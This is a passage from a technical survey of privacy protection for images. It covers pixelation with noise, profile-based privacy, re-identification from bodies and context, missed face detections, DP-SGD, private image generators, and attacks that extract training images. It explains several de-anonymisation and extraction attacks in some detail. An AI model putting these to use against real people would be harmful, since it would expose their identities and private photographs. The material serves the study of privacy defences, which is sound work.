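| 300 (ten seconds of video) | 150 | practically 100% | 99% |

A simple attack on video is to take the median of each block's noisy values across frames. Suppose DP-Pix uses 16 × 16 blocks, m = 16 and ε = 0.5, which gives noise with a scale of 32 grey levels, and a face keeps still for ten seconds. The median of each block's 300 values is typically within two grey levels of the true average, so the attacker ends up with an ordinary pixelated face.

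Plain pixelation has no ε to add up across frames, but video weakens it too. Pixelating a row of 8-bit values 40, 80, 200, 120 in blocks of two gives averages of 60 and 160, which 23,111 possible rows would produce. If the person moves by one pixel while the grid does not move, the second and third values share a block with an average of 140, and only 96 rows fit both frames.

### Reusing one noisy face

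The holder can avoid the build-up by adding noise once and pasting the same noisy face into every frame. Copying is post-processing, so the total ε stays at 0.5 for all 300 frames.

However, the copy must not take anything else from the original frames. A face that never blinks or turns looks wrong, so a designer will want to take the pose and expression from each frame. That information gets no noise, like the attribute maps in IdentityDP, and 300 frames of it show how a person moves and talks.

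Adding the same noise to different frames, instead of reusing one noisy face, breaks the differential privacy guarantee. If a block's true averages in two frames are 120 and 126 and the holder adds the same noise of +30 to both, the released values are 150 and 156. Subtracting them reveals the true change of 6. Footage in which the block changed by 7 could never produce this pair, so the guarantee doesn't hold for any finite ε.

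A reused face also links all the frames it appears in. Within one video this matters little, since clothes and position link the frames anyway. Across separate photographs the face works as a pseudonym, as PerceptFace's consistent changes do. The holder would also have to recognise the person in each new photograph, which made fixed groups impractical for k-Same. Each failure produces another noisy face and adds another 0.5 to the total.

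### Treating each person as a distribution of photographs

Another approach hides who is in a picture without trying to make all pictures look alike. Geumlek and Chaudhuri (2019), in *Profile-Based Privacy for Locally Private Computations*, describe each person by a *profile*, the probability distribution from which their data come. The designer chooses which pairs of profiles to protect. For each such pair, no output may be more than e^ε times as likely under one profile as under the other.

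Suppose a holder publishes only whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Anna smiles in 60% of her photographs and Ben in 40% of his. A smile is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the photograph shows Anna, and no smile is 1.5 times as likely if it shows Ben. Both ratios are below e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the holder can publish the true answer at ε = 0.5. Ordinary local differential privacy at the same ε would require a false answer 38% of the time.

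The guarantee assumes that the attacker may know both profiles perfectly but knows nothing more about the particular photograph. Someone who remembers that Anna smiled that day and Ben didn't can tell them apart. The guarantee therefore holds against an attacker with any number of *other* photographs of the two, but not against one who has the original.

Repeated photographs also weaken this guarantee. Geumlek and Chaudhuri prove that the values of ε add up if the photographs are independent samples from a profile. After 100 independent photographs, Anna's typical mix of smiles makes her about 3,300 times as likely as Ben to be the person photographed. They have no composition result for dependent samples, such as neighbouring frames of a video, which are nearly identical.

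Mahloujifar and colleagues adapt this idea to faces. Person k's profile P_k is the distribution of all photographs of that person's face, from different angles and in different light. If M is the obfuscation method, M(P_k) is the distribution of the obfuscated results. They compare two such distributions by the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

D_α(P, Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1−α),

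where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. As α grows, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio P(y)/Q(y), which is what ε limits in differential privacy.

M satisfies *(N, α, ε)-profile-based privacy* for a group of people if every person k in the group has a set of at least N others such that, for each person l in that set,

D_α(M(P_k), M(P_l)) ≤ ε and D_α(M(P_l), M(P_k)) ≤ ε.

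The definition in *Privacy Blur* has P_k and P_l in place of M(P_k) and M(P_l). Taken literally, it would compare the unobfuscated photographs, and the obfuscation would make no difference. The surrounding explanation compares people's images after obfuscation, so the version with M must be intended.

Under this definition, the limit on an attacker's success rate has to be calculated from N and ε. Suppose 40 people are all indistinguishable from one another at α = 2 and ε = 1, so that N = 39. If a recogniser names Anna correctly with probability p, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that it also outputs "Anna" for each of the other 39 with probability at least p²/e. Since it outputs only one name per picture, its average success rate p must satisfy p + 39p²/e ≤ 1, so p is at most 23%. A k-Same group of 40 would limit the attacker to 2.5%.

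### Blur, masks, pixelation and noise

*Privacy Blur* has a proposition for each of these four methods. Full-precision blurring leaves the divergence between any two people unchanged because no two photographs have the same blurred version. Replacing the face with a constant ("cropping" in the paper) reduces the divergence to zero because everyone's output is the same.

Pixelation can't increase the divergence, and reduces it when a photograph more typical of one person is merged with one more typical of another. Suppose Anna produces one photograph 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and Ben has the reverse. At α = 2 the divergence is 1.18. If both photographs pixelate to the same picture, the divergence falls to zero.

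Mahloujifar and colleagues expect real faces to behave like overlapping bell curves, and state that pixelation increases the overlap. It does so only if the difference between two people varies within a block. Suppose one face is on average 10 grey levels lighter than the other in both pixels of a block, and the pixels vary independently. Averaging reduces the variation but keeps the 10-level difference, so the block average separates the two people as well as the two pixels did together.

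Their proposition that noisy pixelation limits the divergence to αW²/σ², for noise with standard deviation σ, is wrong as stated, and they give no proof. W is the root mean square distance between two people's photographs, after each photograph of one person is paired with a photograph of the other to make that distance as small as possible. Because W is an average, it can be small even when one person has a rare but revealing photograph.

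In one counterexample, each face is reduced to a single block. Anna's block average is always the same. Ben's equals hers in 99% of his photographs, but is 10σ higher in the other 1%, perhaps because they were taken under a bright lamp. Then W² = 0.01 · (10σ)² = σ². Under the proposition, the divergence at α = 2 would be at most 2, but it is actually 90.8. When the input is one of the bright photographs, a typical output makes Ben more than 10^19 times as likely as Anna.

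A correct limit is αW∞²/(2σ²), where W∞ is the *largest* distance between paired pictures in the best possible pairing. Two pictures a distance d apart have divergence αd²/(2σ²) after Gaussian noise, and mixing many such pairs can't raise the divergence above that of the worst pair. In the example the limit is 100, which is above 90.8 as it should be. The original formula remains valid when each person has a single fixed photograph, because the average and largest distances are then the same.

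The corrected limit requires much more noise than the study used. If W∞ is 0.4 in the earlier example of two people whose sixteen block averages all differ by 0.1, the study's noise gives a limit of 100 at α = 2. Lowering that limit to 1 would take ten times as much noise, or about 100 grey levels.

### Why N and ε depend on the data

Mahloujifar and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a general N and ε for a method, because both depend on who is in the group and how their photographs vary. Coarse pixelation might give a man with many lookalikes an N of 200 and a woman with an unusual scar an N of 0. The definition requires N to hold for *every* person, so the whole group's N would be 0. Their experiments measure how often attacks succeed, not N or ε.

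Estimating the two numbers for a real collection would be difficult. A holder has a few photographs of each person, but P_k covers all the photographs that person could produce. W∞ depends on the most unusual of these, the one most likely to be missing from the sample.

In k-Same, the holder chooses k and the algorithm enforces it for any set of faces with one image per person. The data affect only how good the averages look. In profile-based privacy, the holder chooses how much to pixelate, and the data determine how many people blend together. But it allows any number of photographs per person and doesn't require the holder to know who is in them. It is closer to Gross and Sweeney's repair of k-Same, which also relied on a statistical model of people's faces.

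Like k-anonymity, profile-based privacy doesn't hide traits that all of a person's lookalikes share.

### What the rest of the picture gives away

Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a football player whose face the holder has cut out, but whose shirt and number are still visible. They exclude such clues from their analysis. A guarantee for the face region still holds here, but it doesn't stop anyone from identifying the player by the shirt and number.

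Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016) measured the effect in *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, using Flickr albums with about ten named photographs for each of some 600 people in the test. Their system combined features of the head, body and scene, and compared photographs within an album.

| | Same event | Different events |
|---|---|---|
| Heads visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
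| All heads hidden | 71.3% | 23.9% |
| Guessing | about 0.8% | about 2% |

Clothes explain much of the gap between the columns, since people usually wear the same ones throughout an event. Oh and colleagues conclude that having no named photograph from the same event protects a user more than blacking out their head in every photograph. Clear photographs from the same album also make a blacked-out head easier to recognise. In a validation test across different events, they raised the system's recognition rate from 15% to 39%.

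More recent recognisers are built for whole bodies. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) used images in which clothing often covers part of the face. A body recogniser outperformed a face recogniser on them, and combining the two made the results slightly worse. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) tested four body networks on pictures with the face obscured. Obscuring the face reduced how often the right person ranked first more than how often they ranked in the top twenty. An attacker who knows something else about the person can still use a shortlist of twenty.

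One response is to replace the whole body. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) generate a new figure with the same pose and build, but with clothes in randomly chosen colours. On a set of 700 pedestrians, a recogniser ranked a picture of the right person first for 16.9% of the replaced figures, compared with 62.4% of the originals. The 16.9% is still more than a hundred times the rate expected from guessing. Pose and build, which the method deliberately keeps, may account for some of it. For number plates, the system uses Gaussian blur, which an attacker can often reverse.

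Location is harder to hide, because almost anything in a picture can reveal it. Aufschläger and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model placed 99% of users' photographs in the right metropolitan area. When it could search the web and zoom in, its median error for people photographed at private homes was 1.09 kilometres.

*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) presents a tool for removing such clues. A multimodal model lists the details that reveal a picture's location, and other software marks them. An image generator replaces the ones the user selects, and the model then checks the result for any that remain. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro located 40.2% of the unedited photographs to within half a kilometre, and 14.6% of the edited ones. The tool also reduced four models' accuracy at guessing people's relationships by more than 92%.

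Jin and colleagues don't claim to remove all sensitive information, and their method has no k or ε. The final check can find only clues that the checking model recognises. They also exclude attackers who have private knowledge of the people involved, such as a colleague who could work out the address by recognising the kitchen.

Text next to an obfuscated picture can reveal who is in it without any image analysis. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) considers language-model agents that search the web and match details in a text against other sources. A caption such as "our first race since the move to Porto" gives such an agent a race, a move and a city to search for. The image file may also contain identifying metadata. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) re-examined 5,000 web images that had GPS tags and found a precise latitude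 and longitude in 28.6% of them. About 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had somebody's full name in the metadata.

### Matching pedestrians across cameras

To protect the whole picture, including clothes, a guarantee must treat any two images as neighbours. Maris, Matsuda and Yasumoto (2023) apply this definition to images of pedestrians in *Differentially Private Cross-camera Person Re-identification*. They want to let a city follow people from one camera to the next, for example to learn what share of visitors to one place go on to another, while ensuring that a thief who steals the images learns little else from them.

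Their method pixelates each picture, reduces the number of colours and adds Laplace noise. They then train one network to match people across cameras and another to classify gender. One version of the matching network compares each new picture with the average of a person's earlier ones. These are the results on Market1501, a standard set of pedestrian pictures, with blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and eight levels per colour:

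| Privacy loss ε | Right person first | Right person first, using averages | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 39.0% | 78.6% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 38.2% | 77.6% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 38.4% | 78.4% | 64.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 68.2% | 93.2% | 65.5% |
| No noise | 90.7% | 97.7% | 78.3% |

Always answering "man" would be right 57% of the time. Maris and colleagues conclude that their mechanism preserves matching while making the pictures much less useful for other purposes.

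The first row can't be correct if the mechanism satisfies its definition. At ε = 0.001, exchanging one person's picture for another's changes the probability of any output by at most 0.1%. A recogniser's accuracy could therefore be at most 1.001 times that of guessing, which is far below 1% with hundreds of candidates. The stated formula also gives noise with a scale of about 700 million, which should erase every trace of a pedestrian. Either the software added the noise differently, or the test revealed identities in some other way. The study's test on face photographs has the same problem, because a network classified ethnicity correctly 31.8% of the time at ε = 0.001, more than twice the 14.3% expected by chance.

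Maris and colleagues attribute the flat results below ε = 1,000 to a limit on what noise can do. There is a limit with noise this strong, but it should be the success rate of random guessing. The figures show how recognisable the processed pictures were, but they aren't evidence that differentially private pictures can support matching.

The aim conflicts with the definition of differential privacy, because making any two pictures hard to tell apart also makes two pictures of the same person hard to match. k-anonymity conflicts with the aim in a similar way, since nobody can follow one individual among k people who share a picture. *Differential Privacy and K-anonymity for Pedestrian Image Data* (2025) extends the three researchers' work to k-anonymity and reports that both approaches make the pictures much less sensitive while keeping "decent utility". k-anonymous pictures can stay useful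 if the city only needs to follow groups, for example if the same k people share a picture at every camera.

A city that wants only the number of people who walked from one square to another doesn't have to release any pictures. If each person counts at most once a day, the sensitivity is 1, and at ε = 0.5 the noise on the daily count has a scale of two people. But whoever does the counting has to see the real pictures, and someone could steal them before the city deletes them.

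### Faces the detector misses

Every method that obfuscates only part of a picture relies on a software detector to find that part. If the detector misses a face, the holder publishes that face unchanged, whatever the stated k or ε. Mahloujifar and colleagues assume that a good detector is available.

CommonPool is a public training set of 12.8 billion captioned web images. Its download script blurs faces by default, using locations found by a detector called SCRFD. In the curators' test, SCRFD found 90.53% of faces, and Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, found 93.75%.

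Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 randomly chosen images from the set. In 1,445 of them it reported a face where SCRFD had found none. They checked these by hand:

| What the image showed | Images |
|---|---|
| A real human face | 854 |
| A drawing or cartoon | 357 |
| No face | 234 |

Scaled up to the whole set, the 854 images correspond to about 109 million (95% confidence interval: 100 to 119 million). This is a lower bound because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and images in which SCRFD found only some of the faces.

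Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels (about 20 × 20), and many of those would be hard to recognise. But Hong and colleagues also found many high-quality missed faces. Of the 854 images, 52 included a name and 155 a location, in the caption or the picture itself, and 48 showed a child. The risk isn't spread evenly, because the missed faces were darker on average than the detected ones, and Rekognition estimated them to be younger.

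Even a small miss rate matters for a person who appears in many pictures. If a detector finds 90.53% of faces and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds all of someone's faces in 100 photographs is about 0.005%. With a detection rate of 99.9%, the chance would be 90%. Real misses cluster in small, dark or turned faces, so some people will be better protected than this and others less.

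A holder can lower the detector's threshold so that it reports more doubtful cases. Aufschläger and colleagues do this for number plates, which means they also hide some things that aren't plates. They also use a second model to check for anything left over, and send failed cases to a human reviewer. Obfuscating the whole image removes the need for a detector, but the noise has to cover the background as well.

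## Training on obfuscated images, or putting the guarantee in the model

Holders often obfuscate photographs only so that somebody can train a model on them. They can apply the guarantee to the images, by obfuscating them and letting anyone train on the result. Alternatively, they can apply it to the training, by keeping the clear photographs private, adding noise while training on them, and releasing only the model.

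### What a model inherits from obfuscated images

Training on obfuscated images counts as post-processing if it uses nothing else from the originals. A model trained on images with privacy loss ε then has a privacy loss of at most ε, regardless of the model's size or the length of training. Ten models trained on the same obfuscated images still have a total privacy loss of at most ε, because the holder added the noise only once.

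The unit of the mechanism's ε also carries over to the model. A classifier trained on DP-Pix faces with m = 16 has a guarantee that covers a change in at most 16 pixels, far too few to hide a whole face. If the mechanism has no valid ε, as with IdentityDP's finished pictures, the model gets no guarantee from it either. Where there is a valid ε, it is only an upper limit on the model's privacy loss. A network that tells cars from buses probably reveals much less about a passer-by than the pictures it was trained on.

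The argument fails as soon as the developer goes back to the clear photographs. The noise in the picture doesn't cover a label such as "frowning" that somebody assigned by looking at the original. Choosing between finished models can break the guarantee too. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods for generating private images and found that researchers commonly pick the classifier with the best accuracy on the sensitive test photographs. This violates differential privacy and exaggerates the accuracy.

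They fix this by counting each candidate's correct answers on a separate set of sensitive photographs, adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to every count, and picking the candidate with the highest noisy count. At ε = 1, this lowered accuracy by 1.33% on average, compared with 4.48% when they chose by accuracy on the synthetic images. A developer who tunes a model trained on obfuscated photographs needs the same precaution.

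The 1/k limit also holds for a model trained on k-Same faces, under the same premises. In the earlier example, the training set contains three copies of (70, 100) in place of Anna, Ben and Carla. Swapping Anna's original with Ben's would give the same training set and therefore the same model, so the model provides no evidence about which of them was the source of a particular copy. But the model can reveal that the group was in the training data. If all three copies carry the label "hypertension", the model can also learn to associate that label with similar faces, and an attacker who submits a clear photograph of Anna may get the label back. Two models trained on different groupings allow the same intersection attack as two sets of pictures.

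### What hiding faces costs in accuracy

Mahloujifar and colleagues measured how much hiding faces in training images hurts a model's performance. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 object categories, and MetaCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, on 2.1 billion pairs. They also trained models to outline objects and to estimate *dense pose*, which links each pixel of a body to a point on a three-dimensional model of the body.

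| Faces in the training images | ImageNet accuracy | MetaCLIP, accuracy on ImageNet | Outlines (average precision) | Dense pose (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75.85% | 64.83% | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98% | 64.35% | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| One average colour per face | 75.36% | 64.83% | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| DP-Pix, 4 × 4 blocks | 75.33% | 64.67% | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Black box | 75.09% | 64.38% | 34.4 | 61.0 |

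Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that blur preserves the most accuracy and black boxes the least. That fits the pose results, but on ImageNet the black box did slightly better than the blur. The ImageNet differences between the four methods are too small to rank them. With 50,000 test images, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points from chance alone, and separate training runs add more variation.

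MetaCLIP's results on other test sets show how large that variation can be. Its accuracy on German traffic signs rose from 35.52% to 38.98% when faces in the training images were blurred, and fell to 32.94% when they were blacked out. Traffic signs have no faces, so most of this difference is probably random variation between training runs.

A formal mechanism adds very little for object recognition. A black box gives ε = 0 for the face region, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.76 points. Accuracy was 0.24 points higher with DP-Pix, but its noise was far too weak to hide a face. With enough noise to hide one, the model could hardly learn more from the face region than from a black box.

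The case for a formal mechanism is stronger when the task depends on the face. Dense pose estimation depends on it a little, and the black box lowered the score by 2.5 points and the blur by 1.8. Models for expression, gaze or age depend on it much more, but the study didn't test any. A generator trained on images with black boxes over people's faces would presumably learn to reproduce the boxes, which is one reason developers of private image generators train on clear photographs instead.

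### Adding the noise during training

Neural networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent*. At each step, the software takes a batch of training images and calculates each image's *gradient*, a list of numbers that indicates how changing each of the network's weights would affect the error on that image. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error. *DP-SGD* is a differentially private version. Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling*, set it out in roughly these steps:

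1. Form a batch by including each of the N training images independently with probability q.
2. Calculate the gradient g of each image separately.
3. If g is longer than a chosen limit C, shorten it to length C.
4. Add up the shortened gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and adjust the weights.
6. Repeat T times, then calculate the total ε and δ from q, σ and T.

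Suppose a network has two weights and the limit C is 1. Anna's photograph has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Ben's has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so the software shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The sum is (0.9, 1.2). Removing Ben's photograph would change the sum by a distance of exactly 1, and no photograph, however unusual, could change it by more, so the sensitivity is C.

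Under the composition rule, each training step adds to the privacy loss. Choosing batches at random reduces the total, because most steps don't use a given image and an observer can't tell which ones did.

This is the central model of differential privacy, so the noise is added to a sum over thousands of photographs. But the holder has to trust everyone who trains the model, because they work with the clear images. Mahloujifar and colleagues make the same distinction between a trusted party who publishes a trained model and a holder who wants to publish the data.

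Neighbouring inputs are now whole training sets. Under *image-level* differential privacy, two sets are neighbours if they differ by one image, usually because one has an extra image. Three of the twelve methods in Gong and colleagues' DPImageBench originally defined neighbours by replacing one image with another, so their stated ε covers a larger change. DPImageBench applies one definition to all twelve before comparing them.

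The noise affects large networks most. With σ = 1 and 4,000 images per batch, each number in the average gradient receives noise with standard deviation C/4,000. For d weights, the noise has a length of about √d · C/4,000, while the average gradient can't be longer than C. For a million weights, the noise has length 0.25C. For a billion, roughly the size of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it is 7.9C. Current methods therefore train as few weights as possible.

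### Private image generators in 2025 and 2026

A hospital, for example, can use a differentially private generator to publish artificial scans instead of real ones. Generating images is post-processing, so the hospital can publish any number of them without increasing ε.

DPImageBench tests such pictures by training a classifier on them and then running it on real photographs. With the corrected way of choosing classifiers, the best method at each setting gave these results:

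| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of a person in a face photograph (CelebA) | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Tumour cells in a tissue image (Camelyon) | 85.2% | 87.0% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 74.5% | 78.4% |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 15.4% | 33.2% |

The pictures are useful for broad distinctions but much less useful for fine ones. CIFAR-100 has only about 450 training images per category, so the noise is spread over fewer images.

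DP-MERF, one of the twelve methods, adds noise to a short summary of the images' features instead of to the gradients. Its accuracy on CelebA hardly changed between ε = 1 and ε = 10 (81.0% and 81.2%), while the accuracy of DPDM, which trains a diffusion model with DP-SGD, rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. Gong and colleagues found that methods like DP-MERF did better at very small values such as ε = 0.2.

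*Private Evolution* avoids training altogether. In *Synthesize Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Images via Private Textual Intermediaries*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it as a repeated vote:

1. Ask an existing generator for a set of random pictures.
2. Let each private photograph vote for the generated picture most similar to it.
3. Add noise to the vote counts.
4. Draw pictures at random in proportion to the noisy counts, and ask the generator for variations of them.
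5. Return to step 2 with the new pictures.

Adding one photograph changes one picture's vote count by 1, so moderate noise is enough. The noise hides a single photograph's vote for a face, but not hundreds of votes for a shared feature. Wang and colleagues set the sensitivity to 1 for "changing a single image", but that is correct only for adding or removing one. Replacing a photograph can move a vote from one picture to another, which changes the counts by a distance of √2, so the noise would have to be 41% stronger.

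*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, points out that the private photographs never enter the generator, so the holder doesn't have to trust the company that runs it. Wang and colleagues' variant gives up some of this advantage. It starts by captioning every private photograph, then uses the photographs to vote on captions by comparing them with pictures generated from those captions. The captioning models include GPT-4o-mini, an online service. A hospital that used it would be sending its scans to the provider, and ε doesn't cover that disclosure.

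Private Evolution works best if the generator already produces images like the private ones. In DPImageBench, it reached 75.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, close to the best method. On the MNIST digits it reached 32.7%, while the best method reached 98.1%.

In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) use DP-SGD to fine-tune only selected parts of an existing generator. They calculate noisy gradients for the weight matrices in its attention layers, pick the matrices with the largest gradients, and train a small correction for each. For example, a rank-4 correction to a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 weights has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Selecting the matrices uses only 0.17% of the privacy budget at ε = 10.

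On CIFAR-10, with Stable Diffusion as the starting point, a classifier trained on DP-SAPF's images reached 74.6% accuracy at ε = 10. An ordinary fine-tuning method without privacy gave 82.4%, so privacy lowered accuracy by about eight points. DP-LoRA, an earlier private method that trains corrections for all the attention layers, reached only 13.3%, and much of DP-SAPF's reported advantage is over this version. DP-LoRA reached 72.0% when Gong and colleagues limited it to a single type of matrix, and it had reached 77.2% in DPImageBench.

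For faces, the studies report FID (lower is better):

| Method | Face set | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Evolution | CelebA | 44.6 | 40.4 | – |
| DP-SAPF | CelebA | 25.0 | 23.6 | – |
| Voting on captions | MM-CelebA-HQ | 33.3 | – | – |
| DP-LDM | MM-CelebA-HQ | 25.9 | 22.9 | 25.7 |
| DP-Wavelet | MM-CelebA-HQ | 39.4 | 22.2 | 18.2 |

Only figures from the same study are comparable. Wang and colleagues report an FID of 57 for private fine-tuning on MM-CelebA-HQ at ε = 1, while Bayrooti and colleagues got 25.9 from DP-LDM, which is also a private fine-tuning method.

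*DP-Wavelet*, Bayrooti and colleagues' own method, splits a picture into a coarse version of 32 × 32 pixels and several layers of finer detail. DP-SGD trains a generator on the coarse versions only, and a public model then fills in the detail. Unlike the last steps of HYDRO and IdentityDP, this last step really is post-processing, because the public model never uses the private photographs. Bayrooti and colleagues assume that the captions are public, so a caption that describes a particular person has no protection.

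All the methods in the table start from a model already trained on public images, and ε covers only the private set. If Anna's holiday photographs were in the web data used to train Stable Diffusion, private fine-tuning doesn't remove them. It can also be hard to tell how much the private images contributed. On MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes, DP-LDM had an FID of 13.2 before it was trained on any private images and 12.8 after training at ε = 1.

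### A bound on reconstruction instead

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, argue that differential privacy is stricter than many holders need. If the fear is that someone will reconstruct a private photograph, the holder can limit that directly. Let p₀ be the best possible chance of reconstructing some training image closely enough without access to the model, and p the best chance with access. Their guarantee, a form of *PAC privacy*, is

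p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ β.

If p₀ is 2.5%, a β of 0.1 limits p to about 12%, and a β of 0.5 limits it to about 30%.

To meet the limit, the holder trains a small add-on to a public generator many times on resampled versions of the private data and measures how much the results vary. The holder then trains the add-on once more and adds noise once, with more noise in the directions that varied more. In Miao and colleagues' tests, this usually produced better pictures than DP-SGD at a matching level of reconstruction privacy.

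The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because it averages over all the datasets that the holder might have collected, so an unusual photograph can be more exposed than β suggests. The proof also assumes that the holder knows the true variation, but the algorithm estimates it from a limited number of training runs. Limiting the reconstruction of photographs also doesn't hide who is in them. In one test, a generator learned a particular subject from a few pictures, and Miao and colleagues count better preservation of the subject's identity as a success of their method.

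### Getting training images back out

Ordinary generators sometimes output near copies of their training images. The best-known demonstration is a 2023 attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. As Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recount in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, the attackers took captions from the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures for each. If at least ten of a caption's 500 pictures were almost identical, the attackers compared those pictures with the training data. Out of 175 million pictures, they confirmed 94 extracted images by a strict measure and 109 by eye. They also recovered 1,280 training images from smaller models trained on CIFAR-10.

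An attacker no longer needs the captions. Sharma and Martiniani start from any picture, add noise until it is almost unrecognisable, let the model remove the noise, and repeat this thousands of times. Most pictures keep changing, but some return almost unchanged in every cycle, and many of these are memorised training images. In Stable Diffusion, one run settled on a picture of a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles. The picture was a shop's template, which appears on many websites with different artworks on the wall. They also found stock photographs and watermarks, so the experiment is stronger evidence about widely copied pictures than about private portraits.

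*MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest attack, which steers the generator towards its training data. A diffusion model usually makes smaller errors on images it was trained on, so the attacker can estimate from the error whether a picture was in the training set. At selected steps of the generation, the attack adjusts the half-finished picture to make that error smaller. Some adjustments reduce the error without bringing the picture closer to a training image, so the attack averages the adjustment over recoloured, resized, shifted and partly cut-out versions of the picture. Mei and colleagues extracted hundreds of images within 131,072 attempts, with a higher success rate than Carlini's method. Their attack needs the model's weights, whereas Sharma and Martiniani's needs only control over the noise.

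Obfuscating the images before training changes what such an attack can recover. If the training images had black boxes over the faces, even a perfect copy of one has a black box over the face. If the faces were pixelated, the attacker gets a pixelated face and can run a parrot attack on it. Faces that the detector missed can be recovered in full.

DP-SGD makes the copying itself unlikely. Suppose an attack would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a near copy of Anna's photograph if the photograph were not in the training set. At ε = 10, including the photograph can multiply that chance by at most about 22,000 and add at most δ. Gong and colleagues use a δ of about 5 in ten million for CelebA, so the total stays below one in a million. An ε of 10 can therefore give real protection against reconstruction, though it gives little against an attacker who only wants to confirm a suspicion.

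The calculation doesn't work for duplicates. If the training set contains a hundred copies of a picture, removing one changes very little, and that is all image-level differential privacy guarantees. But Carlini and colleagues targeted the most duplicated images.

Some defences reduce copying without a guarantee. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) groups them by whether they act during the original training, during later fine-tuning that makes a model "unlearn" certain examples, or during image generation. The paper's own method acts during generation, steering the model away from a memorised prompt. An attacker who has the weights can skip that step.

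### One person in many photographs

The generators above protect single images, but people often appear in more than one. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026), which introduces another private generator, states that neighbouring datasets differ by a single image. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, or about 20 each. By group privacy, an image-level ε of 1 becomes 20 for a person with 20 photographs, and the standard formula gives a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing.

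A calculation from the noise itself is less extreme but still discouraging. Suppose an attacker wants to find out whether a person's photographs were in the training set, and a coin toss would be right half the time. If the whole training run behaves like a single release with Gaussian noise, which is a common approximation, the attacker can be right at most this often:

| ε per image | One photograph | Twenty photographs |
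|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 99% |
| 10 | 82% | practically 100% |

DP-SGD can be adapted to protect people instead of single images. The software would draw people for each batch, combine the gradients of all of a person's photographs, and shorten the combined gradient to length C if it is longer. Each person could then change the sum by at most C, however many photographs they appear in. But the data holder would have to know which photographs show the same person, which requires names or face recognition, and a group photograph would belong to several people. Training would also average over fewer units, about 10,000 people in CelebA instead of 200,000 images.

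### Mixing or perturbing the training images

InstaHide, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed in 2020, was meant to let outsiders train on private images without seeing them. It blends each private photograph with several other pictures in random proportions, then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values. The designers argued that undoing the mixture would take too much computation, but they didn't prove a bound like ε. Carlini and colleagues soon broke it. Taking absolute values removes the effect of the sign flips. A neural network can then learn to tell whether two mixtures contain the same photograph, and each photograph appears in many mixtures because training uses a new mixture each time. This lets the attacker group the mixtures by photograph. Each mixture is a weighted sum of unknown pictures, and enough sums determine the pictures, as in the four-pixel example.

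People can also protect their own portraits before posting them, with small perturbations like those in *Location Matters*. That method changes 5% of the pixels, chosen to disrupt the encoder that Stable Diffusion uses to compress images. Models fine-tuned on four altered photographs per person generated faces with a similarity of at most 0.15 to the real ones. Choosing the pixels at random instead raised the similarity from 0.07 to 0.68. Such perturbations have no formal bound, and the person can't alter the photographs again once somebody has downloaded them.

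### Comparing the two routes

Hiding the faces first protects people from everyone who handles the data afterwards, including the developers and anyone who steals the training set. It doesn't hide clothes, backgrounds or any faces that were missed. DP-SGD covers all of these because it limits the entire image's influence on the model, but the clear photographs still exist and someone has to guard them. A data holder can combine the two by blacking out the faces and then training on the resulting images with DP-SGD.

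Privacy loss also accumulates differently. A holder who obfuscates the photographs once can allow any number of models to be trained on the result. With DP-SGD, each new model trained on the same photographs adds to the total ε, and so does each trial run whose results influence the final choice. Generating a differentially private synthetic set once and training all the models on it avoids these repeated additions.

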